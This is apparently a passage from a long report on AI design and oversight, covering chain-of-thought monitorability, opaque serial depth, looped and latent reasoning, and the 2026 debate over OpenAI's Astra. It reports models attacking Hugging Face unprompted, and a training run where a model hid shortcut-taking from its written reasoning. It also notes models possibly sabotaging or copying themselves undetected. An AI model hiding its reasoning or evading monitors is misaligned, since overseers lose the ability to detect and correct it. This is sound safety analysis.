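Scientist AI and most of the other designs above would require developers to leave the dominant architecture for one that might be easier to aim. Readable reasoning, by contrast, is an advantage of the dominant architecture, the transformer, which currently does much of its hardest reasoning in a chain of thought that people can read. Some newer designs let a model do more of this work as latent reasoning, in internal numbers, which can make the model cheaper or more capable. Developers therefore already face a version of the trade-off between capability and aimability, and they argued about it in public in September 2026.

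Readable reasoning makes a model easier to monitor, which can help developers see that they have aimed it badly. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that the policy analyst Peter Wildeford pointed out that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

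### Why a transformer has to write things down

Information about each token moves only up through a transformer's layers, and attention lets a layer use information about earlier tokens. If layer 50 computes an intermediate result, layer 3 can't use it while the model is producing the same token. The model can only get the result back to layer 3 by writing it as text, which enters at the first layer on the next run. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues concluded in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps in a transformer must pass through the chain of thought at some point.

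Dependent steps can't happen at the same time. A model can add up 500 prices largely in parallel, by adding them in pairs and then adding the results. But suppose entry 1 in a set of hospital records refers to entry 412, which refers to entry 87, and so on for 500 entries. The model can't look up each entry until it has read the one before it. If each layer could follow one reference, a model with 60 layers would have to stop at least eight times to write down which entry it had reached.

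Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a model's propensity to think out loud when it doesn't have to. Propensity is the weaker protection because further training could remove it. Necessity ensures that the text contains some of the information the model is using, but a person might not understand that information, and the model could do other relevant reasoning internally. People can usually follow a chain of thought because pretraining on human writing taught the model to use words roughly as people do.

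Korbak and colleagues also left open whether a model needs long reasoning to cause the worst harms. They thought it probably would to sabotage a project or copy itself to another computer undetected. But deleting a hospital's database might take very little reasoning if someone had already given the model access.

### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind, 2026) turns this argument into something engineers can calculate. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation a system can perform without passing through a human-readable step. Counting layers gives a rough estimate, but engineers disagree about what counts as a layer, so the paper uses circuit depth, a measure from the theory of computation.

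A circuit breaks a calculation into gates, each of which does something simple, such as adding two numbers. The depth of a function f is the number of gates on the longest path through the shallowest circuit that computes it:

$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C} \max_{P \text{ in } C} \text{length}(P)$

Here C is any circuit for f of reasonable size, and P is a path from an input to an output. Without the limit on size, a gigantic table listing the answer to every possible input would make any function look shallow. To get from depth to opaque serial depth, someone marks the readable points in the system, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. If $f_u$ is the function that computes readable point u from the readable points before it, then

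$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_u \text{Depth}(f_u)$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output.

- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a fixed function, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second layer, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds them in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step), which makes 4.
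- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them, which takes 3 steps.

The network's total depth is 9. Suppose a system runs this network ten times, each time on the previous result. If it writes every result as text, its opaque serial depth is still 9. If it passes each result straight back into the network instead, the depth can reach 90, although the weights are the same.

It is very hard to prove that no shallower circuit exists, so published figures are upper bounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, using T for the number of tokens in the context.

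| Model | Bound on depth | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only about 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps, even for the largest model.

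Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of the many small networks in each layer, aren't reliably shallow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded that these designs are likely shallower after testing one with 91 billion weights, of which 11 billion were active for any one token. Their software put its depth at 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The software assumed a much shorter text for the mixture-of-experts model, but by the hand-derived formula, that accounts for only about 128 steps of the difference. A stronger reason to doubt their conclusion is a later Google model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, which uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion weights at a time but has a depth bound of 21,235, compared with 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B.

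Recurrence changes the depth much more. A recurrent network carries an internal state from each token to the next, so an unreadable chain of computation can run the whole length of a text. With L layers and D numbers in each internal description, the depths grow roughly as follows.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
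| Latent chain of thought with K steps | K × L × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory that lasts between tasks | no limit set by L, T or D |

In a standard transformer, T appears only inside a logarithm. In a recurrent network, the possible chain length grows in proportion to T, so a text of 100,000 tokens allows a chain at least 100,000 steps long. The last row is the worst case because a model could write notes that people can't read, use them to reason further, and repeat this indefinitely.

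### Looped and latent designs

A looped transformer sends each token through the same block of layers several times before it produces the next one. Two passes through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120, so looping doesn't have to make a model deeper. But the developer could later increase the depth by running the block ten times instead of two. A looped transformer can still write a chain of thought that people can read, although they can't read the computation between one token and the next. Kahn's description of the final answer as the model's only readable output is therefore not quite right.

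According to Kahn, studies have found that looped transformers match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Reusing a block reduces the number of stored weights, but each pass takes as much arithmetic as a separate block of the same size, so looped transformers save arithmetic only if they need fewer passes overall.

A latent chain of thought goes further. COCONUT, a 2024 method from Meta, takes the final internal description h that a model would normally use to choose a word and feeds it back in as the next input:

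$\text{standard: } x_{t+1} = \text{embed}(\text{word chosen from } h_t) \qquad \text{latent: } x_{t+1} = h_t$

Latent reasoning is attractive because choosing a word discards most of what the model has computed. The mixture-of-experts model above has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so each choice of token carries at most about 17 bits of information. The model's internal description has 2,048 numbers, which at 16 bits each could hold 32,768 bits, or about 1,900 times as much. A network wouldn't use all of that capacity, but it could keep several unfinished ideas at once where text would force it to pick one.

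Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a simple formula for comparing such designs. They work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and use slightly different gates from Google's researchers. For a standard transformer with L layers, internal descriptions of d numbers and a text of S tokens,

$\text{depth} \approx L \left(4 \lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$

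A model with 60 layers, 8,192 numbers and 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Running all its layers twice doubles this to 10,320, while 1,000 steps of latent reasoning instead raise it to about 5 million. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. The depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years, while developers have made models reason for longer mainly by having them write more.

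Latent reasoning may not replace readable reasoning, even if no rule forbids it. According to Google's study of its DiffusionGemma model, pretraining makes natural language a strong starting point for reasoning, and a developer would probably need a lot of further training to move a model away from it.

### DiffusionGemma

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) shows why depth can mislead until someone examines what passes between the steps. DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model that Google DeepMind adapted from Gemma 4 26B A4B. It starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises them all together, up to 48 times, until they form a passage, then moves on to the next canvas.

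Between revisions the model passes on the current tokens, which people can read, and an unreadable list of numbers for each position. If these lists count as opaque, the model's worst-case depth is 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the Gemma model it came from. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would make it roughly seven to ten times as deep as the Gemma model.

The lists turned out to be less mysterious than they looked. Each is an average of the vectors that represent words, weighted by how likely the model thinks each word is:

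$s = \sum_w p(w)\, e_w$

If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, it passes on 0.6 times the vector for "cat" plus 0.4 times the vector for "dog". Engels and colleagues kept only the information about words with a probability above 0.03. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science, so it apparently didn't need the information about less likely words.

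They then checked whether the surviving words made sense, using 800 requests from real users. Even after the first revision, more than 85% of these words matched, or were similar in meaning to, the final word in that position or one nearby. The model was mostly passing along guesses about its final text. If the lists count as readable, the model's depth falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the original Gemma. A monitor could also tell about as much from DiffusionGemma's reasoning as from Gemma 4's.

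This is good evidence that a design can look opaque on paper and be fairly readable in practice. But the result is less reassuring than the figure of 1.1 suggests, because the experiment showed only that the model could do without the extra information on those tests, not that the unrestricted model never uses it. A cautious developer could run the restricted version, since it performs as well.

People may also be able to read each step without understanding how the steps fit together. The researchers asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. It first wrote 9, worked through the reasoning further down the canvas, then changed the answer to 8, which is right if 400 itself doesn't count. Someone who read only the finished text would think the model had written 8 before the reasoning.

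In another task, the model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers, and only then replaced it, so the final text didn't show a 3 that the model had needed for the answer. Engels and colleagues warn that their findings depend on how Google built and trained this model, and that a lot of training on results alone could make a similar model much harder to read.

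### The dispute over Astra

On September 1, 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, also called looping, in part of its forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". "Neuralese" is a nickname for internal numbers that a model can reason with but people can't read. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

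Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought and had worked to preserve it since its first reasoning models. He and other OpenAI researchers criticised the report as alarmist and said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep its models' reasoning legible. Pachocki later said the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He expected monitoring to get harder, but for reasons that didn't depend on architecture.

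People on both sides, including Pachocki and the critics Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, were co-authors of the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. The paper suggested that developers consider whether to go ahead with a new architecture whose reasoning people can't monitor, and record the decision in the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release. Constantin (2026) pointed out Pachocki's co-authorship in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

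OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, released on September 3, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The overview doesn't mention architecture. It also reports that Astra was better aligned, with about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A model can therefore become more aimable and less monitorable at the same time, which is awkward because developers rely partly on monitoring to confirm that they have aimed a model well.

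#### Whether looping was to blame

Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 warning, had by then joined OpenAI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that he attributed the decline to more intelligent models rather than to changes in architecture. A more capable network can do more reasoning in a single pass without being any deeper.

Pachocki's factor of two is reassuring about the most extreme possibility, that Astra reasons for thousands of latent steps, because such a model would be far deeper. But Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. At the usual pace, even a doubling of depth would take years. They think the cause of the decline is unclear, but that greater depth could have contributed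 significantly.

OpenAI published more evidence on November 10, a week before its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next version of Astra. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, measured how well models reason without writing anything and how well they can control what they write. Some changes in architecture improved reasoning without text, and so did lower perplexity in the pretrained model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. If L is its total loss on n tokens,

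$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/n}$

so a perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lowering this number is the whole purpose of pretraining.

These results partly support both sides. Critics were right that architecture can matter, and Pachocki was right that models would become harder to monitor even if the architecture stayed the same. He and his colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies but expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), published in December, collects further evidence that better pretrained models can do more without written reasoning. If so, keeping the standard transformer would slow the loss of readable reasoning but wouldn't stop it.

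#### The fear of precedent

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about what might follow it. If the leading company uses a little looping without much trouble, others may copy the technique and extend it until nobody can read any of the reasoning. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and asked him to lead work on an industry standard. Kokotajlo thought the standard would need careful technical specifications as well as political will.

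This worry depends on whether there is a natural place to stop adding passes, not on whether looping explains Astra's lower monitorability. Looping provides no such place, since the number of passes can rise gradually. A latent chain of thought would be a clearer break because the depth jumps by a factor of hundreds or thousands. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) questions whether looping is related to hidden chains of thought at all. That is a fair question about a model with a few extra passes, but the critics are concerned about what happens as the number of passes grows.

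### Readable architectures can still lose readable reasoning

Keeping a model shallow doesn't ensure that its text is informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a clear example. In a small training run that didn't contribute to any product, a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning reward without really doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

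According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

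The architecture had not changed. The penalty was meant to make the model more honest about its work, but the easiest way to avoid it was to stop writing about shortcuts. A developer who watched only the reasoning would have thought the training was working.

Training can also work in the other direction. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for chains of thought that were informative about their own final outputs. In the mathematical sense they used, a chain of thought C is informative about an output Y if knowing C reduces the uncertainty about Y:

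$I(C; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$

where H measures uncertainty. The method doesn't need anyone to label good and bad reasoning. It improved monitorability in all three of the models they tested whose reasoning earlier training had made less informative. If this works for leading models, developers could repair some of the damage without giving up a more efficient design. It can't restore the necessity that Korbak and colleagues described, though. A model that can finish a task without writing would be thinking out loud only because someone had trained it to.

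### What readable reasoning costs

One of two rough ways to estimate the alignment tax of readable reasoning is to calculate how much computing power a developer could have saved with a looped design. If looping cuts the computing power needed by 50% to 90%, a standard transformer needs 2 to 10 times as much for the same performance. With effective compute growing fourfold a year, that is a delay of about 0.5 to 1.7 years. The delay for a leading model could be much shorter, because results from research models may not carry over and a little looping may capture part of the saving while leaving most of the reasoning in text. But even a factor of two is a large expense for a company that runs its models billions of times.

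The other estimate concerns how much a model writes. In an OpenAI study from 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally more monitorable. A developer can therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can be about as capable and easier to monitor, but uses more computing power overall. The compute for an answer is roughly proportional to the size of the model, N, times the number of tokens it writes, T, so the penalty is

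$k = \frac{N_{\text{small}} \times T_{\text{small}}}{N_{\text{large}} \times T_{\text{large}}}$

As a hypothetical example, if the smaller model were half the size and wrote three times as much, k would be 1.5, meaning 50% more compute. Users would also wait longer for answers.

Either overhead is far below the 100 to 1,000 times that Gao and colleagues estimated for weight-sparse transformers, although readable text reveals much less than a network whose individual connections people can trace. Readable reasoning also has a commercial disadvantage because it is easier to copy than hidden reasoning. Rivals can train their own models on any chain of thought they can see. A company could reduce this problem by showing the text to its monitors but not to its customers.

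A firm commitment to preserving chains of thought in their present form might also reduce safety. Korbak and colleagues warn that it could rule out better methods. For example, rewarding each step of a model's reasoning might greatly improve its alignment while making the text slightly less revealing. They think a developer could reasonably accept that tradeoff.

### Proposed reporting rules

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to develop standard measures of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. These were recommendations from individual researchers, not commitments by their employers.

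Redwood's researchers want companies to report their architectures' capacity for latent reasoning and for unreadable communication between models. Depth is useful for this because engineers can calculate it before training begins, from the architecture, the training plan and the intended use. They can measure monitorability only once they have a model to test, after the company has spent most of the money. A company with a secret architecture could report its depth as a multiple of a published model's, which would let outsiders check the baseline. Pachocki made a similar comparison with GPT-4, whose architecture is unpublished.

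The main difficulty is deciding what counts as readable, because a company could make a deep model look shallow by labelling its internal states as text. Sheffield and colleagues propose three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce these outputs by imitating material that people can understand, such as text or code.
- Developers haven't added outputs without a human meaning, such as invented "thinking" tokens.
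- They haven't trained the model to use ordinary tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

A weighted average of several words fails this test, because models don't encounter such averages in ordinary text. Taken literally, the rule would seem to classify DiffusionGemma's lists of numbers as opaque, although Engels and colleagues found them largely readable. The model could then have 28.6 times the depth of Gemma 4 if the lists count as opaque, but 1.1 times if they count as readable. A strict rule is easier to apply before training and harder to argue around, but it could discourage designs that turn out to be harmless.

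The rule is deliberately lenient about ordinary training. Reasoning that becomes garbled during reinforcement learning still counts as readable, and the text from Google's accidental run would too. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want companies to report depth alongside direct measurements of monitorability. They also suggest that companies disclose when they train a shallow model on a deep model's outputs, since the shallow model might inherit some of the deep model's dangers. Similarly, draganover asks all the leading companies to publish how their models' ability to work without written reasoning changes with perplexity, as OpenAI has done.

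Reporting wouldn't by itself stop anyone from building a deeper model. Winter (2026) goes further in *Suspicious Minds*, arguing that making AI more capable must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. A rule like that would need a threshold, and nobody has agreed on one. OpenAI writes in its system card for Astra that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but Gizmodo found no explanation of how it would define the limit. Pachocki had himself written in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". *Astra is hard to monitor* singles out this line as alarming from a company whose main bet is on such monitoring. Without a threshold fixed in advance, each small loss of monitoring can look acceptable compared with the last, and a company has an obvious reason to accept it if its rivals already have.

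## Whether advancing a more aimable design lowers risk

Even if researchers agreed that one design was more aimable than the standard one, funding and developing it might not reduce risk. The work could bring dangerous capabilities sooner, improve the standard design as well, or produce something worse than either.

### Differential development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for differential technological development, which means trying to slow down technologies that make a catastrophe more likely and speed up those that make it less likely. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the example of delaying advanced AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology while investing in AI safety and biosafety, but warns that the necessary coordination may be hard. The order in which technologies arrive matters a lot. For instance, a vaccine does far more good if it exists before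 someone engineers a dangerous virus than if it arrives a year afterward.

*Differential technology development* (2022), by Sandbrink and colleagues, turns this into a funding principle for governments, companies and philanthropists. It recommends advancing safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous; defensive technologies, which protect people from it; and substitutes, which offer similar benefits at lower risk. Wind power, for example, is a substitute for coal. A more aimable AI design would be a substitute for the standard one, while better alignment training for existing models would be a safety technology.

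People can apply the principle only if they can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives relative to others. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, and that the principle can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to replace the dominant kind of AI.

A substitute also has to displace the riskier technology. Wind turbines don't cut emissions if people burn as much coal as before. And advances in the substitute must not make the riskier technology more powerful. To see how much these conditions matter, let q be the probability that the safer design is the first to reach a dangerous level of capability. If $r_{\text{safe}}$ and $r_{\text{risky}}$ are the chances of catastrophe when each design gets there first, the overall risk is

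$R = q\, r_{\text{safe}} + (1-q)\, r_{\text{risky}}$

In an invented example, the more aimable design has a 5% risk and the riskier design has a 20% risk. Raising q from 10% to 30% lowers the overall risk from 18.5% to 15.5%. But if the same work also speeds up the riskier design, people have less time to prepare for it. If that raises its risk from 20% to 25%, the overall risk becomes 19%, slightly higher than the 18.5% from doing nothing.

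The formula assumes that only the first design matters. If companies build both and either could independently cause a catastrophe, the risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 24%, compared with 20% from the riskier design alone.

Some transfer would be welcome. If weight-sparse transformers helped people understand ordinary ones, the standard design could become more aimable. Transfer is a problem when it mainly adds capability. For example, if LawZero found a much better way to predict the consequences of actions, another company could use it to build an agent that was better at choosing harmful actions.

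### Technology coupling

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a further danger he calls technology coupling, in which work on one technology may also lead to another. His example is whole brain emulation, scanning a particular person's brain in great detail and running a copy of it on a computer. The copy might keep the person's values, so nobody would have to write them down. But the same research could first produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's principles without copying any particular brain.

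Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, explains why Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI the least safe of the three main routes to human-level AI. It would be messier than a system designed from scratch, and therefore harder to align, and it would lack the compassion that an emulation might inherit. Eth draws expected safety as a J-shaped curve. Safety falls as a design becomes more like a brain, then rises steeply as it approaches a complete copy, so researchers who stopped partway would have reduced safety.

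Someone could therefore think emulation safer than ordinary AI and still have good reason not to fund it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% with emulation, 20% with ordinary AI and 40% with neuromorphic AI, and that a push for emulation produces emulation first with probability p and neuromorphic AI otherwise. The push beats ordinary AI only if

$0.1p + 0.4(1-p) < 0.2$

which requires p to be above two thirds. These risks are invented too, but they show that a promising goal isn't enough if the research may well stop short of it.

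Eth proposes advancing only the tools that help emulation more than neuromorphic AI. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's fine details, while designing a neuromorphic system mostly requires understanding the brain's principles. Eth favours tiny probes that could record activity inside a living brain at a scale smaller than a cell, because he thinks emulation is unlikely without them. However, he also expects these probes to help neuroscientists work out how neural circuits function, which neuromorphic designers want to know.

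Even successful emulation might only postpone the danger, because people could still build more powerful AI afterwards. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, says that promoting emulation looks better to someone who is pessimistic about people solving the control problem and less worried about neuromorphic AI or the later transition to more powerful AI. Eth is more hopeful. He thinks emulations of capable, ethical people could think much faster than their originals and would be well placed to make the later AI safe.

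Language-model agents may be a more recent case of coupling. Christiano thought that understanding agents made of readable steps would be marginally useful at best for systems trained end to end. But a task that measures how well an agent works can also be used to train it, if software can score the result. Developers later trained agents on long tasks with reinforcement learning. They would probably have done so without the earlier work on agents, so this is weak evidence that the work made matters worse.

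### Christiano's overhang estimate

Christiano considered language-model agents unusually safe for their level of capability. He also gave a reason to improve them early that didn't depend on this. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on the software that turns models into agents, many cheap improvements would be left undone, which Christiano called an overhang. Once agents became profitable, companies would rush to make those improvements, and AI would advance very quickly. Making some of them earlier would leave fewer to be made all at once.

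He guessed that speeding up AI by one day now, through better agents, would slow it by about half a day later. He also guessed that a day with very powerful systems would be worth about twice as much as a day now, because researchers could study failures more like the ones they feared and governments would take the problem more seriously. If r is the number of days returned later and v is the value of a later day compared with one now, the net gain is

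$V = rv - 1$

With r = 0.5 and v = 2, the gain is zero. Christiano was open to values of r from 0 to 0.9, and thought a later day might well be worth more than twice as much.

| Days returned later (r) | Later day worth the same (v = 1) | Worth twice as much (v = 2) | Worth four times as much (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
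| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

The timing argument alone therefore supports almost any conclusion within the range of Christiano's guesses. Any safety advantage of agents has to be added to these figures, and he tentatively thought the total was positive. He still strongly discouraged people from speeding up agents for the sake of safety, because capabilities researchers would make the same improvements anyway. He was mainly defending the publication of information about what models can do.

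The value of r also depends on how much other people are investing. Speeding up every kind of AI progress by a day brings powerful AI a day closer and returns nothing, so Christiano reasoned that r must average zero across all kinds. It should be above zero in neglected areas and below zero in crowded ones. Agents were fairly neglected in early 2023, but by late 2026 they are central to the leading companies' work, so his estimate of half a day is probably much too high for them now.

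Advancing a design now gains time later only if other people would eventually have made the same improvements. If nobody else was ever going to develop weight-sparse transformers, making them more capable today wouldn't make later progress any less sudden, so a neglected design isn't a better candidate on these grounds.

#### When no rival is close

A commenter on Christiano's post doubted that agents needed promoting, since companies would build them anyway if they were clearly the easiest route to powerful AI. Promoting agents would make sense if some riskier route were about as easy, but the commenter didn't know of one. Friends had suggested older kinds of reinforcement learning agents, but admitted that these looked substantially harder to build.

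One reply was that developers still had a choice within the same route, because they could combine better agent software with a smaller, safer model. This defence is reasonable but depends on developers accepting the smaller model. If they put the better software around their largest model, they gain capability without displacing anything.

People who consider the dominant paradigm the less aimable one face a different problem, which is that it has no close rival. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports no mature or even nascent alternative that seems nearly competitive with it. Extra funding for a distant rival isn't redundant, but the dominant paradigm may become dangerous before the rival can replace it. LawZero's plan to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail partly avoids this problem, because a guardrail is a safety technology in Sandbrink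 and colleagues' sense and can reduce risk while the dominant paradigm stays in use.

### Whether a pause could favour worse designs

Another way to help a safer design is to slow work on the competing one. In 2023 many people were calling for a pause on training larger models, and Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the nonprofit EleutherAI, argued against one in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She thought developers would exploit loopholes in the rules, for instance by building models that used fewer weights more efficiently, and that this would distort research in ways hard to predict.

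Belrose also called neural networks "white boxes", because developers can read and change every weight and can compute which changes would improve any behaviour they can score. Parents and pet owners can't do this to a brain. She noted that some brain-inspired networks are harder to train, because parts of them don't allow the usual calculation of gradients. Her points suggest how a pause could lead to less aimable designs, though she didn't argue this herself. If today's networks are unusually easy to adjust, rules that discourage researchers from using them may lead to designs that are harder to adjust.

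Looped transformers, for example, can need fewer stored weights and less computing power than standard ones, so a limit on either weights or training compute would make them more attractive. If developers complied by adding more passes through the same layers, their models would do more of their reasoning where people can't read it.

Steven Byrnes, who expects language models to stop improving before they reach the most transformative levels, had a related concern about limiting very large training runs. If he is right about language models, powerful AI will require new algorithms, and a limit could send more researchers looking for them. It would also make the cutting edge cheaper to reach, so more groups could compete. On the other hand, it would leave researchers with weaker coding assistants and AI companies with less profit to reinvest. Byrnes thought the net effect would probably be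 faster progress on algorithms, but he wasn't confident.

A long pause might favour cruder methods too. Belrose pointed out that the computing power a dollar buys had been doubling every 2.5 years, which over ten years gives

$2^{10/2.5} = 16$

times as much. Bostrom shared Yudkowsky's concern that more hardware lets people build AI with less understanding. When a pause ended, a method that had been too wasteful to compete might have become practical. Holden Karnofsky, in *We're not ready*, was similarly concerned that new ways of scaling could fall outside a ban and lead to extremely fast progress. And Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* notes that the companies most concerned about safety are also the most likely to obey, so less careful companies might choose the next design.

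#### Replies to Belrose

In a comment on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Zach Stein-Perlman argued in reply to Belrose that a pause should set a high ceiling on training compute. In his illustration, dangerous AI would otherwise arrive with a training run of $10^{30}$ operations, and GPT-4 had used about $2 \times 10^{25}$. Many of Belrose's concerns would apply to a ceiling of $10^{23}$, which would forbid models that already existed, but not to one of $10^{28}$. A high ceiling would give developers less reason to abandon their usual methods, though they would still have some, since Stein-Perlman expected better algorithms to lead to powerful AI even under the ceiling.

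David Manheim objected that Belrose was attacking a straw man. He wanted monitoring and international rules that would eventually allow systems shown to be safe, rather than a temporary halt by a few countries. Such rules could cover new designs as well as large models. Belrose replied that enough countries were unlikely to agree.

Byrnes rejected the description of neural networks as white boxes. He wrote that a trained network is like a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation, and that having lots of knobs on the outside of a black box doesn't make it transparent. Belrose answered that running gradient descent takes almost no resources and that she expected it to be enough for alignment. Byrnes was right about transparency, but being able to adjust a network does matter for aimability, as Belrose argued, even when nobody understands the mechanism. However, the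 CoinRun agent shows that gradient descent can leave the wrong goal in place.

The danger that a pause will push research in a bad direction is therefore greatest when it limits only size or compute. A limit on opaque serial depth, by contrast, would discourage latent reasoning instead of rewarding it. Timing also matters, because a short, late pause would leave researchers little time to develop a different paradigm, whether better or worse. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which considers the interests of people alive today, often favours moving quickly to very capable AI and then pausing briefly.

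### A full switch or several designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a nearly complete switch to more interpretable and bounded architectures. An international body would work on developing them, starting with models at about GPT-4's level, while its members restricted the training of black-box models elsewhere, partly through export controls on AI chips. If the body couldn't show that a system was safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence.

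This plan addresses displacement directly by restricting the riskier design instead of relying on a better one to outcompete it. According to the proposal itself, however, there is little empirical evidence for safer architectures, and pursuing them could be dangerous. If the chosen design turned out to be hard to aim, the field would have given up performance for nothing and would have fewer people experienced in the alternatives. MIRI's failed search for new foundations illustrates the risk, though the rest of the field could carry on in that case because it hadn't joined in.

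Funding several designs reduces this risk. Suppose that a whole budget spent on one design gives it a 40% chance of becoming both aimable and competitive, and that a quarter of the budget gives it a 20% chance. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of four designs succeeds is

$1 - (1 - 0.2)^4 \approx 0.59$

The advantage of splitting the budget disappears if each design needs a large minimum investment. If a quarter of the budget gives each of four designs only a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 34%, so concentrating the money would be better. That figure also assumes the designs fail independently. LeCun's architecture and Guaranteed Safe AI both need someone to write down what counts as harm, so if nobody can do that well enough, both may fail.

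Company research has little such variety. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found only two papers on "safety by design", its category for paradigms that might be fundamentally safer than deep learning, such as Guaranteed Safe AI and systems based on brain emulation. Shifting a small share of safety spending to this category would take little away from work on current models.

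But variety also adds risk, because every design that becomes powerful is another possible source of catastrophe. A funder could limit this by paying for small prototypes and comparisons of how often each design learns the wrong goal, and funding large training runs only after one design did clearly better. This would keep several options open without making all of them capable. To displace the standard design, the better one would still have to win customers, or governments would have to restrict the standard one.

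## How research communities have chosen their methods

If AI researchers selected designs by aimability, they would be changing their methods on purpose. They have changed their methods several times since the 1950s, but mostly for reasons other than aimability. Outside AI, biologists and programmers have sometimes chosen safer tools even though they were slower or less convenient.

### Perceptrons after 1969

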